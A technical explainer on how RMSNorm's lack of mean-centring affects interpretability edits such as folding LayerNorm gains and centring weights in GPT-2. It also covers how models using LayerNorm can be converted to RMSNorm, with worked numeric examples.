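# What changes for weight folding and residual-stream decomposition when RMSNorm drops mean-centring

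## The residual stream, LayerNorm, RMSNorm and the mean direction

Layer normalisation rescales each internal vector in a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, to a standard size before the next part of the network uses it. Two versions are widely used. LayerNorm, from 2016, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, from 2019, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

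The choice matters little for training, since RMSNorm takes somewhat less compute and works about as well. It matters more in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained models compute their answers. Much of that work was developed on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which uses LayerNorm. Researchers relied on LayerNorm's mean subtraction to rewrite GPT-2's weights in a simpler form that gives the same predictions. Most open models released since 2023 use RMSNorm, and part of that rewriting is invalid for them because RMSNorm keeps a single direction in the space of internal vectors that LayerNorm removes.

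### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector of d numbers at each token position. The width d is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary item, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Each layer has two sublayers: attention, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Each sublayer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and writes to it by adding its output. After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

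With e for the embedding, a_l for the attention output of layer l and f_l for its MLP output, the stream after L layers is

x = e + (a_1 + f_1) + (a_2 + f_2) + … + (a_L + f_L).

Because this is a plain sum, an analyst can ask how much any one term contributed to a prediction. What complicates the question is the normalisation between the stream and each reader. In the usual layout, called pre-norm, a layer computes

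x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

and a final Norm stands in front of the unembedding. The normalised vector goes only to the sublayer. The stream itself carries on unnormalised, and Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, point out that its length therefore grows as the layers pile up their outputs.

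The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, in which x′ = Norm(x + Attention(x)). Because the normalisation acts on the stream itself, each layer rescales everything that earlier layers wrote, and the stream is no longer a plain sum of the layers' outputs. The field moved to pre-norm to make training easier, and the gain for interpretability was a side effect. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a freshly initialised post-norm model has large gradients near the output, which make training unstable unless the learning rate starts very small and rises slowly, a schedule called warm-up. On a German–English translation task, a post-norm model reached a BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) of around 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up.

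### The two formulas

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, wanted a replacement for batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron using statistics from other training examples and so fits badly with sequences of varying length. Their method takes its statistics from a single vector. For a vector x with coordinates x_1, …, x_d, the mean m and the variance s² are

m = (x_1 + … + x_d) / d

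s² = ((x_1 − m)² + … + (x_d − m)²) / d

and LayerNorm, in the form that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives for transformers, is

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − m**1**) / √(s² + ε) + b.

Here **1** is the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The gain g and the norm bias b are learned vectors of width d, the same for every token. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when all coordinates are equal. The 2016 definition has no ε, but *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) notes that every implementation known to its authors adds one.

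RMSNorm comes from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It replaces the standard deviation s by the root mean square r:

r² = (x_1² + … + x_d²) / d

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(r² + ε).

RMSNorm usually drops the bias as well. The source code of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability work, describes RMSNorm as having neither centring nor a bias term (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/rms_normalization.py*, 2026). A normalisation's scale is the number it divides by, s in LayerNorm and r in RMSNorm. From here on, ε is zero unless it appears in a formula.

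### Mean subtraction as a projection

Summing the coordinates of x is the same as taking its dot product with **1**, so m = **1**ᵀx / d. Putting this into the numerator of LayerNorm gives

x − m**1** = x − **1** (**1**ᵀx) / d = Px, where P = I − **1** **1**ᵀ / d.

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) gives P as a fixed matrix with (d − 1)/d in every diagonal entry and −1/d everywhere else. P sends **1** to zero, since **1** minus its own mean is zero, and leaves unchanged any vector whose coordinates sum to zero. Applying it twice does the same as applying it once. P is therefore the orthogonal projection onto the hyperplane perpendicular to **1**. The direction of **1** is the mean direction, and LayerNorm removes m**1**, the component of x along it.

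The division comes next. The length of Px is √d · s, by the definition of s, so dividing by s leaves a vector of length exactly √d. LayerNorm before its gain and bias is therefore a projection followed by a rescaling to length √d. RMSNorm before its gain is the rescaling alone: the length of x is √d · r, and dividing by r again gives length √d. Since the root mean square of Px is s, the two are related by

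(x − m**1**) / √(s² + ε) = Px / √(r(Px)² + ε),

where r(Px) is the root mean square of the projected vector. In words, LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied to Px, and this is exact even with ε included.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction, P, is linear and the same for every token, so we can multiply it into adjacent weight matrices, but the scale s depends on the token. Elhage and colleagues observed that mean subtraction zeros out one dimension of the space and that everything in LayerNorm apart from the scale is a fixed affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). The simplification of GPT-2's weights starts from that observation.

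The vector lies in the hyperplane only before the gain is applied. Multiplying by unequal gains tilts it out, and adding the norm bias shifts it further, so the output of a full LayerNorm can have a nonzero mean. The output still carries no information about m, because g and b are the same for all tokens while m varies from one to the next. Gupta and colleagues call the loss irreversible for this reason.

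### How the two scales differ

Write each coordinate as (x_i − m) + m and square it. Averaging over the coordinates gives

r² = s² + 2m · (average of x_i − m) + m².

The middle average is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel, and so

r² = s² + m².

This is Pythagoras' theorem with every term divided by d. The vector x is the hypotenuse, Px and m**1** are the two perpendicular sides. The angle θ between x and **1** follows from the usual formula for a dot product. The dot product is dm, the length of x is √d · r and the length of **1** is √d, so

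cos θ = dm / (√d · r · √d) = m / r.

Gupta and colleagues reach the same relation from the other side, by showing that the length of the mean vector m**1** equals the length of x times cos θ. (For negative m the cosine is negative too, and the length is the absolute value.) The sine of the angle is s / r. Splitting x into its two pieces and dividing by r then ties the outputs together:

x / r = (s / r) · (Px / s) + (m / r) · **1**.

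The left side is RMSNorm without its gain. The right side is LayerNorm without gain or bias, shrunk by the factor s / r, plus a constant m / r in every coordinate. The two norms agree when m is zero, as Zhang and Sennrich noted.

When the residual vector is nearly perpendicular to **1**, the change of scale is much smaller than the added constant. If m / r is 0.1, the scale factor s / r is √0.99, or about 0.995, a change of half a percent. The added constant is 0.1 in every coordinate, compared with a typical coordinate size of 1, and a component whose input weights align with **1** could easily pick it up. A small m / r measured in a trained model can therefore make the change of scale negligible without making the added constant negligible.

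### A vector to check by hand

For example, if d = 4 and x = (3, 1, −1, 1), the coordinates sum to 4, so m = 1 and Px = (2, 0, −2, 0). The first row of P is (3/4, −1/4, −1/4, −1/4), and its product with x is (9 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 2, which matches the first coordinate of Px. The variance is s² = (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2 and the mean square is r² = (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3, which equals s² + m². The cosine of the angle between x and the mean direction is 1/√3, or about 0.577, so the angle is about 55 degrees and a third of the squared length of x lies along the mean direction.

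The following values leave out gain and bias.

| Input | m | s² | r² | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = (3, 1, −1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |
| 2x = (6, 2, −2, 2) | 2 | 8 | 12 | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |
| x + **1** = (4, 2, 0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 6 | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.63, 0.82, 0, 0.82) |
| Px = (2, 0, −2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) |
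| **1** = (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0), given ε > 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Doubling x changes neither output. Adding **1** to x leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged but changes every coordinate of RMSNorm's output by unequal amounts, because the larger mean also raises the scale from √3 to √6. The vector in the last row has only a mean component, so LayerNorm maps it to zero, while RMSNorm preserves it.

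### Why RMSNorm dropped the subtraction

Zhang and Sennrich had two reasons for dropping mean-centring. The first was to reduce training time. In a recurrent translation network written in TensorFlow, a thousand training steps took 399 seconds without normalisation, 665 with LayerNorm and 501 with RMSNorm. The second was a conjecture about why LayerNorm helps training. LayerNorm makes a network insensitive to both rescaling and shifting (re-centring) of the vector it normalises, and Zhang and Sennrich proposed that only the insensitivity to rescaling matters, so re-centring is "dispensable".

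They report savings of 7 to 64 percent of running time, but the top of that range comes from a variant that estimates r from a small part of the coordinates. Full RMSNorm saved between about 7 and 41 percent. The transformer's saving was at the low end, with time per thousand steps falling from 248 seconds to 231, because a transformer runs fewer normalisations in sequence than a recurrent network does. Translation quality hardly changed. On two English–German test sets, the LayerNorm transformer scored 26.6 and 27.7 BLEU, and the RMSNorm transformer scored 26.8 and 27.7.

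That is decent evidence that a transformer can train without re-centring, but not evidence about what the trained network does with the mean direction without the subtraction. The paper's setting also differs from the residual stream. Zhang and Sennrich, like Ba and colleagues before them, define the method on the summed inputs to a layer's neurons, which are computed by applying a weight matrix. A pre-norm transformer normalises the stream before applying the reading weights. Ba and colleagues remark that LayerNorm's insensitivity to rescaled or shifted weights does not hold in that arrangement. LayerNorm is still insensitive to a shift of the stream itself along **1**.

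There is also some evidence that subtracting the mean is useful. An attention score is the dot product of a query with a token's key, and Brody and colleagues treat the normalised vector as the key, with the weight matrices absorbed into the query. LayerNorm's projection makes every key perpendicular to **1**, so a query pointing along **1** scores zero with all of them and attends to all tokens equally. With RMSNorm, the same query's score with x above is 4/√3, about 2.3, and its scores with other tokens depend on their means. Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer of width 8 to name the most frequent token type in a sequence, a task that calls for this kind of even attention. Across ten random seeds, the models without the projection needed three times as many training steps to learn the task.

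Width 8 is tiny, and Brody and colleagues report that the effect is less evident in larger models, which can presumably spread attention evenly in other ways. They also note that a linear layer can express the projection, so a network that needs it can learn it. On balance, the 2019 conjecture looks right for training large models, and developers have acted as if it is.

### Which models use which norm

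GPT-2 and the open models that followed it most closely use LayerNorm, while Meta's Llama models use RMSNorm. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists the later Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families as using RMSNorm, but only as background and without citing a report for each, so it is worth checking a particular checkpoint's configuration file before relying on this. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives the developer's own account of the normalisation in Trinity Large.

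| Models | Norm | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, GPT-J 6B, Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B | LayerNorm | Gupta and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | Gupta and colleagues |
| T5, LLaMA, Mistral | RMSNorm | TransformerLens |
| Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek | RMSNorm | *Bug or Feature²* |
| Trinity Large | RMSNorm before and after each sublayer | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |

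Trinity Large departs from plain pre-norm in a way that matters for taking the stream apart. Each sublayer computes

x′ = x + RMSNorm₂(Sublayer(RMSNorm₁(x))),

with a further RMSNorm before the unembedding. The developers set the gains of the second norm to 1/√L at the start of training, L being the number of layers, which keeps each early write small. The stream is still a plain sum. But a sublayer's output now passes through a division by its own root mean square on the way into the stream, so the writing weights no longer determine the write by a fixed linear map. RMSNorm₂ does not subtract a mean either, and whatever the sublayer produces along **1** can enter the stream with the rest.

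## Gain folding and weight centring in GPT-2

Every LayerNorm step except division by the scale is a fixed map, so it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), which compares attention heads in GPT-2, folds the gain and the norm bias into the weights and biases that follow. Researchers who study GPT-2 usually make three further edits to remove parts of the weights that cannot affect a prediction.

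All five edits happen once, when the model loads. In the formulas below, W_in and b_in are the weights and bias of any component that reads the stream, W_out and b_out are those of any component that writes to it, and U is the unembedding. G is the diagonal matrix with the gain on its diagonal, so that Gy = g ⊙ y, and n = Px / s is the normalised vector before gain and bias. A reader behind a LayerNorm then computes

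W_in (Gn + b) + b_in.

### Folding the gain into the reading weights

Matrix multiplication is associative, so W_in (Gn) = (W_in G) n. The new reading weights are

W_eff = W_in G,

which is W_in with column j multiplied by g_j, and the norm no longer needs a multiplier. The proof requires the gain to be the same for every token and to sit directly in front of a linear map. Mean subtraction plays no part in it, so the same fold works for RMSNorm.

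A norm's gain has to go into every matrix that takes the norm's output, since any matrix left out would receive an unscaled input. In each GPT-2 layer, the norm before attention feeds the query, key and value matrices of every head, and the norm before the MLP feeds the MLP's input matrix. The final norm feeds the unembedding.

Folding can be checked by hand on a norm with gain g = (2, 1, 1, 1) and an MLP neuron with input weights w = (2, 1, 0, −1). For x = (3, 1, −1, 1), the normalised vector is n = (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). Without folding, multiplying n by the gain gives (2.83, 0, −1.41, 0), whose dot product with w is 5.66. Folding multiplies w by the gain instead, which gives (4, 1, 0, −1), and the dot product with n is 4 × 1.414, also 5.66.

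### Folding the norm bias into the next bias

The term W_in b is the same for every token, so it can join the reader's own bias:

b_eff = b_in + W_in b.

This formula uses the original W_in, not W_eff, because LayerNorm adds b after multiplying by the gain. If b = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the neuron has no bias of its own, the new bias is 2, and using W_eff by mistake would give 4.

Some layers that read from the residual stream have no bias to fold the norm's bias into. According to the reference page for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the library first gives such a layer a bias of zeros, as it does for GPT-Neo's queries, keys and values. GPT-2's unembedding also has no bias, so folding in the final norm's bias creates one, Ub, with one entry per vocabulary token. Each entry shifts its token's logit by a fixed amount in every context.

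By default, TransformerLens also used to fold the value biases into the attention layer's output bias, for a reason unrelated to normalisation. The attention weights at each position sum to 1, so a head's value bias adds the same vector to the layer's output wherever the head attends. The fold multiplies each value bias by that head's output weights, adds the results to the output bias and sets the value biases to zero. If the norm bias has already been folded into the value biases, part of it also ends up in the output bias, which the layer adds at every position.

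Once the gain and bias are removed from the norm, it only centres its input and divides it by its standard deviation. TransformerLens replaces the norm with a simpler module that does this. Comments in *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026) describe the module's output as a vector with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

### Centring the reading weights

The coordinates of n sum to zero. Adding a multiple k of **1** to any row w of W_eff therefore leaves the output alone:

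(w + k**1**) · n = w · n + k (**1** · n) = w · n.

Since k is free, we can choose it to make the row's own mean zero. For the whole matrix this is

W_eff′ = W_eff P,

which subtracts from each row its average over the d coordinates. Among all the rows that give the same output, the centred one is the shortest, because it has no component along **1**. In the example, (4, 1, 0, −1) has mean 1 and becomes (3, 0, −1, −2). Its dot product with n is 3 × 1.41 + 1.41, which is 5.66 as before.

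The gain has to be folded in before centring. An unfolded row multiplies Gn, which need not sum to zero when the gains are unequal (here it sums to 1.41). Centring the original w gives (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5), and then folding in the gain gives (3, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5). That row's dot product with n is 4.95, so the neuron would receive the wrong input.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) has the same ordering problem. It writes the linear part of LayerNorm as GP divided by the scale, where G is the gain matrix and P is the centring matrix. This is correct for a column vector x, because GPx subtracts the mean before multiplying by the gain. But the Primer uses row vectors, and multiplying a row vector by GP applies the gain first, so the product should be PG. The two products are equal only if all the gains are equal, so it's worth checking the order before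 turning the formula into code.

The Primer also folds 1/s into its matrix, treating s as a constant, so the matrix is valid for only one token at a time. TransformerLens leaves the division by s in the forward pass, so one set of folded weights is exact for every token.

Centring the reading weights makes part of the norm redundant. Because PP = P, the centred weights give the same output from x / s as from Px / s, so the mean is needed only to calculate s. Wang (2026) likewise notes in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that, after folding, the only input-dependent difference between what a component reads and the raw stream is the factor 1/s.

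### Centring the writing weights

A component that writes to the stream can also lose its mean:

W_out′ = P W_out and b_out′ = P b_out.

Weight centring takes each column of W_out and subtracts the column's mean over its d coordinates. It does the same to each token embedding and to GPT-2's positional embeddings, which are learned vectors for each position in the text.

The proof goes layer by layer. The residual stream is a sum of writes and P is linear, so subtracting the mean from every write changes the first sublayer's input from x to Px. LayerNorm applies P to its input, and PPx = Px, so the scale and the normalised vector are unchanged. The sublayer therefore computes the same attention pattern or neuron activations, and its write is P times its old write. The same argument applies to each later layer up to the unembedding, so the logits do not change.

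Centring a matrix that reads from the residual stream is valid because its input sums to zero, which we can check from the norm directly before it. For a matrix that writes to the stream, we have to check that every later component removes the mean from the stream before using it. If even one component read the stream without a LayerNorm, centring the writing matrix could change that component's output.

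Suppose that x in the example is the sum of an embedding e = (4, 3, 2, 3) and an MLP output f = (−1, −2, −3, −2), whose means are 3 and −2. Before centring, the two vectors look nearly opposite. After centring, both are (1, 0, −1, 0), and their sum is (2, 0, −2, 0), which is Px. Any LayerNorm reader therefore receives the same contribution from the embedding as from the MLP. Of the 38 units of squared length in e, 36 lie along **1**, and centring removes them before any reader receives them.

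Wang calls this component "dead mass", and it matters for any measure that depends on the size of a weight matrix. Wang's coupling coefficient, which scores how well one component's output weights line up with another's input weights, is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where R is the reader's matrix, W the writer's, and ‖·‖ the square root of the sum of squared entries. According to Wang, centring the writers changes nothing about any coupling. That is right for the product RW, since the centred reader removes the mean component anyway. The denominator does change, because ‖W‖ shrinks. For the neuron with row (3, 0, −1, −2) and the embedding e, C is 0.17 with the raw embedding and 0.76 with the centred one. Wang computes every published coefficient on centred weights, so the discrepancy does not affect the results, but coefficients from uncentred weights would not be comparable with them.

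### Centring the unembedding over the vocabulary

The last edit has nothing to do with normalisation. A language model turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_t = exp(z_t) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_V)),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Subtracting the same number k from every logit multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by exp(−k), which cancels. Logits of (4, 2, 0) and (2, 0, −2) both give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

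Let ū be the average of the rows of U, which has one row per token. Vocabulary centring replaces each row u_t with u_t − ū, which lowers token t's logit by ū · n. This amount varies with the text, but at any one position it is the same for every token in the vocabulary, so the probabilities don't change. If we also subtract the average of the bias Ub, the logits at each position average zero, and each one measures how far its token is above or below the average token. The reason given in TransformerLens for this edit is that components that add something to every logit no longer mislead an analyst tracing where a logit came from.

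The unembedding U reads the stream, so it goes through both kinds of centring, which are easy to confuse. GPT-2 small has a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so U has 50,257 rows and 768 columns. Centring U as a reading matrix subtracts from each row its mean over the 768 coordinates and leaves every logit unchanged. Vocabulary centring subtracts from each column its mean over the 50,257 tokens and shifts the logits. Centring U one way does not centre it the other way. For example, the rows (1, −1, 0, 0) and (3, −3, 0, 0) each sum to zero, but their average is (2, −2, 0, 0), so they are not centred over the vocabulary.

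Writing-weight centring and vocabulary centring are even easier to confuse in the code. The documentation in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, the source file of the library's original model class, describes both as subtracting a mean over the last axis of a matrix. The library stores matrices with inputs first and outputs last, so the last axis is the residual stream's width for a writing matrix and the vocabulary for the unembedding.

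### Why one shared matrix becomes two

GPT-2 uses a single matrix E as both embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying. Row t of E is the vector that enters the stream when token t appears in the text, and the logit for token t is the dot product of that row with the output of the final norm. The edits break the tie because they change the embedding and unembedding differently. Subtracting each row's mean from the embedding gives EP. The unembedding is also multiplied by the final norm's gain, which gives EGP, and then its average row over the vocabulary is subtracted.

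Folding the final gain into a shared matrix would rescale every embedding, so all the layers would receive the wrong input. Centring the shared rows alone would also change the logits, although a row's mean has no effect when the row serves as an embedding. Subtracting k**1** from a row lowers that token's logit by k times the sum of the coordinates of Gn + b. That sum is generally not zero, because the gain and bias act after the mean subtraction. It is 2.41 for the g, b and n of the example.

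Software that applies these edits has to store separate embedding and unembedding matrices, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. This adds about 38.6 million parameters to GPT-2 small. The standard Hugging Face code for GPT-2 has no place for a separate unembedding matrix or an unembedding bias, so it cannot hold the fully edited model.

Splitting the matrix does not undo the effects of training with a shared one. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, points out that tying may change how the model learns to represent tokens. It reports that subtracting the token embedding from the stream just after the first MLP lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The later layers evidently get what they need about the current token from the first MLP's output and hardly use the embedding itself. In GPT-2 small, the first layer therefore supplies much of the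 information about token identity that one might attribute to E alone after the split.

### What changes inside the edited model

The edited model makes the same predictions as the original, but some of its internal vectors differ.

| Edit | Mean taken over | Logits | Stored vectors that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold the gain and the norm bias | no mean involved | same | each norm's output, from Gn + b to n |
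| Centre the reading weights | width, for each row of W_eff | same | none |
| Centre the writing weights | width, for each column of W_out | same | the stream, from x to Px, and every embedding and sublayer output |
| Centre the unembedding | vocabulary, for each column of U | all shift by the same amount | the logits |

These edits leave attention patterns, neuron activations and the scale s unchanged, but they change the vectors in the residual stream, so mixing the two versions of the model can cause errors. A linear probe, for example, classifies a residual-stream vector by its dot product with a learned direction v. Moving a probe from the original stream to the centred one changes its output by m(v · **1**), which varies with the token. The output stays the same if v sums to zero, but the probe's training does not guarantee this.

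The edits leave the model's predictions unchanged only in exact arithmetic. In floating point, the edited weights round differently from the originals. The differences are tiny at 32-bit precision, but for models loaded at lower precision, TransformerLens issues a warning that recommends skipping the edits.

The library also turns off edits for models that do not meet the edits' conditions. It neither folds the gain nor centres the writing weights for OLMo 2, an open model whose norms come after the sublayers. It skips three edits for the experimental "shortformer" design, in which the query and key weights multiply the sum of a normalised vector and a positional vector. Folding the gain into those weights would rescale the positional vector too. The library turns off vocabulary centring for models with logit soft-capping, which squeezes each logit into a fixed range before the softmax. Adding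 the same constant to every logit before soft-capping can change the capped logits by different amounts.

### How the practice spread

The idea goes back to a short passage on layer normalisation near the end of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Elhage and colleagues start from batch normalisation, which uses fixed statistics after training and is therefore a fixed affine map that the neighbouring weights can absorb completely. LayerNorm can be absorbed in the same way except for its division by a scale, and dividing by a single number commutes with every matrix along the path. They propose folding everything else into adjacent parameters and treating the scale as a weight on the paths that run through that norm.

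They also noted that two paths through different sets of layers pass through different scales, which makes their strengths hard to compare. Five years later, Wang described the same limitation for the coupling map. One scale multiplies everything a component reads at a given position, so it doesn't change the ranking of the components that feed into it. But a chain through several layers picks up an unknown factor at every step.

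Elhage and colleagues mention another shortcut, which does not work for GPT-2. In their small models, the residual stream before the first layer holds only the token's embedding, so they could normalise every row of the embedding matrix in advance and skip the first norm. GPT-2 adds a positional embedding before the first layer, so the scale depends on both token and position, and a table with one row per token cannot store it.

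Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, released TransformerLens the following year, and the library made these edits routine. By default, its loading function folded the norms, centred the weights that write to the residual stream and centred the unembedding. Its documentation links back to the 2021 passage. From then on, many people who loaded GPT-2 for interpretability work were studying an edited model.

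The library's explanatory notes give the algebra for deleting the mean direction, which amounts to reducing the model's width by one. Their author admitted to having no idea why removing this dimension should be useful, and to not being convinced that it is. This doubt is about LayerNorm's design, and it fits Zhang and Sennrich's finding that networks train about as well without the subtraction. It is not an argument against centring the weights. If the components that read GPT-2's residual stream receive nothing along the mean direction, anything the writing weights contain along it is an accident of initialisation and training, and an analyst is better off without it, whatever purpose the subtraction serves.

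*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) uses these edits to analyse neuron weights. The study compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points and found that 1 to 5 percent of neurons had close counterparts in the other models, meaning neurons that were active on the same inputs. Most of that comparison used neuron activations, which the weight edits do not alter. The second half of the study works from the weights, and an appendix lists the preprocessing steps: fold the gain and bias, centre the reading weights, centre the writing weights, and centre the unembedding. The stated purpose is to remove irrelevant components so that cosine similarities between weights have mean 0.

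Gurnee and colleagues' finding about "entropy neurons" would be hard to trust without centring. These neurons appear near the end of the network and have large output weights that are almost perpendicular to the unembedding. When one is active, the final norm's scale rises sharply, so all the logits shrink towards each other and the model becomes less confident without much change in the ranking of its predictions. In uncentred weights, a neuron's output weights could also be large because they lie mostly along **1**, a direction that LayerNorm removes and that has no effect on the scale. Centring removes this component before anyone measures the weights, so it can't explain large centred output weights that are almost perpendicular to the unembedding.

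Other GPT-2 studies describe the same preparation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) repeats the steps in almost the same words. *Copy Suppression* reports enabling every weight-processing option and says that the output probabilities are identical. It is right to refer to probabilities, because vocabulary centring changes the logits. The paper adds that its LayerNorm then does no centring. The library's module does still subtract the mean, but this has no effect because centred writing weights have already made the mean zero.

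TransformerLens has since changed its default. According to the version 3 migration guide, the new loading function keeps the original Hugging Face weights, and users who want the edits must call `enable_compatibility_mode`. According to a footnote in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, version 3 dates to April 2026, and version 4 removed the old loading class in September 2026. A GPT-2 analysis written for the old defaults can therefore produce different weight norms and stream vectors after an upgrade, even though the model's predictions are the same. Anyone reproducing an older result needs to know which version or which edits were used.

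## Converting a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model

After we centre GPT-2's writing weights, the coordinates of its residual stream sum to zero at every position. Their mean m is therefore 0, and the identity r² = s² + m² gives r = s. LayerNorm and RMSNorm then compute the same thing, with or without ε, so we can swap one for the other without changing any prediction. RMSNorm usually has no bias term, so we must first fold the norm bias into the reading layers.

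### Replacing the norms at equal width

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, worked out this conversion to make pre-norm transformers faster. They make three modifications:

1. Subtract the mean from the vector that enters the first layer.
2. Centre the weights and bias of the linear layer at the end of every sublayer.
3. Replace every LayerNorm with RMSNorm, including the final one.

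The second modification depends on a lemma about linear layers. Write μ(y) for the mean of the coordinates of y. Any linear layer y = Ax + b splits into

y = (PAx + Pb) + μ(y)**1**.

The part in brackets is the same layer with centred weights and bias. We can compute those once and store them, so centring the output adds no work at inference.

Jiang and colleagues also state that the stream's mean stays at zero throughout if and only if the first vector and every later write have zero mean. This is because each sublayer adds the mean of its output to the stream's mean. Leaving one write uncentred can therefore change the model's output after the swap to RMSNorm, whereas it has no effect if we keep LayerNorm. Suppose we centre the embedding in the running example, which gives (1, 0, −1, 0), but forget to centre the MLP output (−1, −2, −3, −2). The stream is then (0, −2, −4, −2). LayerNorm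 still gives (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0), but RMSNorm gives (0, −0.82, −1.63, −0.82).

Rounding also leaves a small mean in the stream. This seems harmless in practice. When Jiang and colleagues converted ViT-H/14, a large pre-trained image classifier, its ImageNet validation accuracy did not change.

Jiang and colleagues also describe the reverse conversion, which replaces RMSNorm with LayerNorm and may add any multiple of **1** to each column of the writing weights. This conversion is valid only if the stream already has zero mean. They distinguish their converted models from models such as Llama, whose training never imposed a zero mean. The vector x = (3, 1, −1, 1) could occur in a Llama-style stream, and the two norms give different outputs for it.

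### Which LayerNorms can be replaced

The 2023 conversion is specific to transformers. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, ask the same question about any neural network. Their column-centred constraint requires every column of a linear layer's weight matrix to sum to zero, which forces the layer's output to have zero mean for every input. (They treat a bias as one more column.) To decide whether a LayerNorm can become an RMSNorm, they trace its input backwards through the network. What happens next depends on the operation the trace meets:

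- At a linear layer the trace stops successfully, since we can centre that layer's columns.
- At a multiplication by a single number it continues, because scaling keeps a zero mean at zero.
- At an addition it follows every branch, and all of them must succeed.
- At an operation whose output always has zero mean it stops successfully.
- At anything else, such as a ReLU or a softmax, it fails.

Guo and colleagues also trace the output of each layer they centre to check that it reaches only LayerNorms. If it reaches anything else, centring could change the network's predictions.

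Concatenation makes the trace fail because the LayerNorm after it subtracts one mean from the whole joined vector. Suppose one layer outputs (3, 1), another outputs (−1, 1), and the network joins them into (3, 1, −1, 1). LayerNorm subtracts 1 from every coordinate and gets (2, 0, −2, 0), but centring the two outputs separately gives (1, −1, −1, 1). The right amount to subtract from the first layer's output depends on the second layer's output. GPT-2 concatenates the outputs of its attention heads, but it then multiplies them by the attention output matrix, so the trace stops at that matrix and doesn't reach the concatenation.

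Guo and colleagues report that they can replace every LayerNorm in the language models GPT-2, BERT, Phi, BLOOM and OPT, and in the image model ViT. By their count, most of these models need an extra centring step after the embedding.

| Model | LayerNorms | Replaceable under the strict rule | Replaceable with extra centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ViT, Phi, OPT (each) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| BERT | 25 | 24 | 25 |
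| BLOOM | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| VMamba (an image model that is not a transformer) | 51 | 0 | 36 |

GPT-2 can be converted despite the zeros. All 25 traces fail at the embedding, because Guo and colleagues don't class it as a linear layer and every norm in a pre-norm model takes as input a sum that includes it. But looking up a token's embedding is the same as multiplying the embedding matrix by a vector with a single 1 in it. We can therefore split GPT-2's shared embedding matrix and then centre the token and positional embeddings in advance, with no extra computation at inference.

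The figure of 24 for BERT is more doubtful. BERT is post-norm, so one LayerNorm's output forms part of the next one's input. Guo and colleagues treat that output as zero-mean, but their analysis leaves out the gain and bias, and BERT has both. Jiang and colleagues note that a post-norm model with a gain and bias needs an explicit mean subtraction at runtime.

Converting a model to RMSNorm makes inference modestly faster. Guo and colleagues found that it cut inference time by about 2 to 12 percent on an A100 GPU, with batches of two 1,024-token sequences. Converting GPT-2 took 0.065 seconds, which the faster model would recover in about 105 forward passes. Larger models have less to gain. Jiang and colleagues saved up to 10 percent on small models with GPT-3's architecture, but from GPT-3 XL upwards normalisation took less than 1 percent of inference time, so changing the norm could save no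 more than that.

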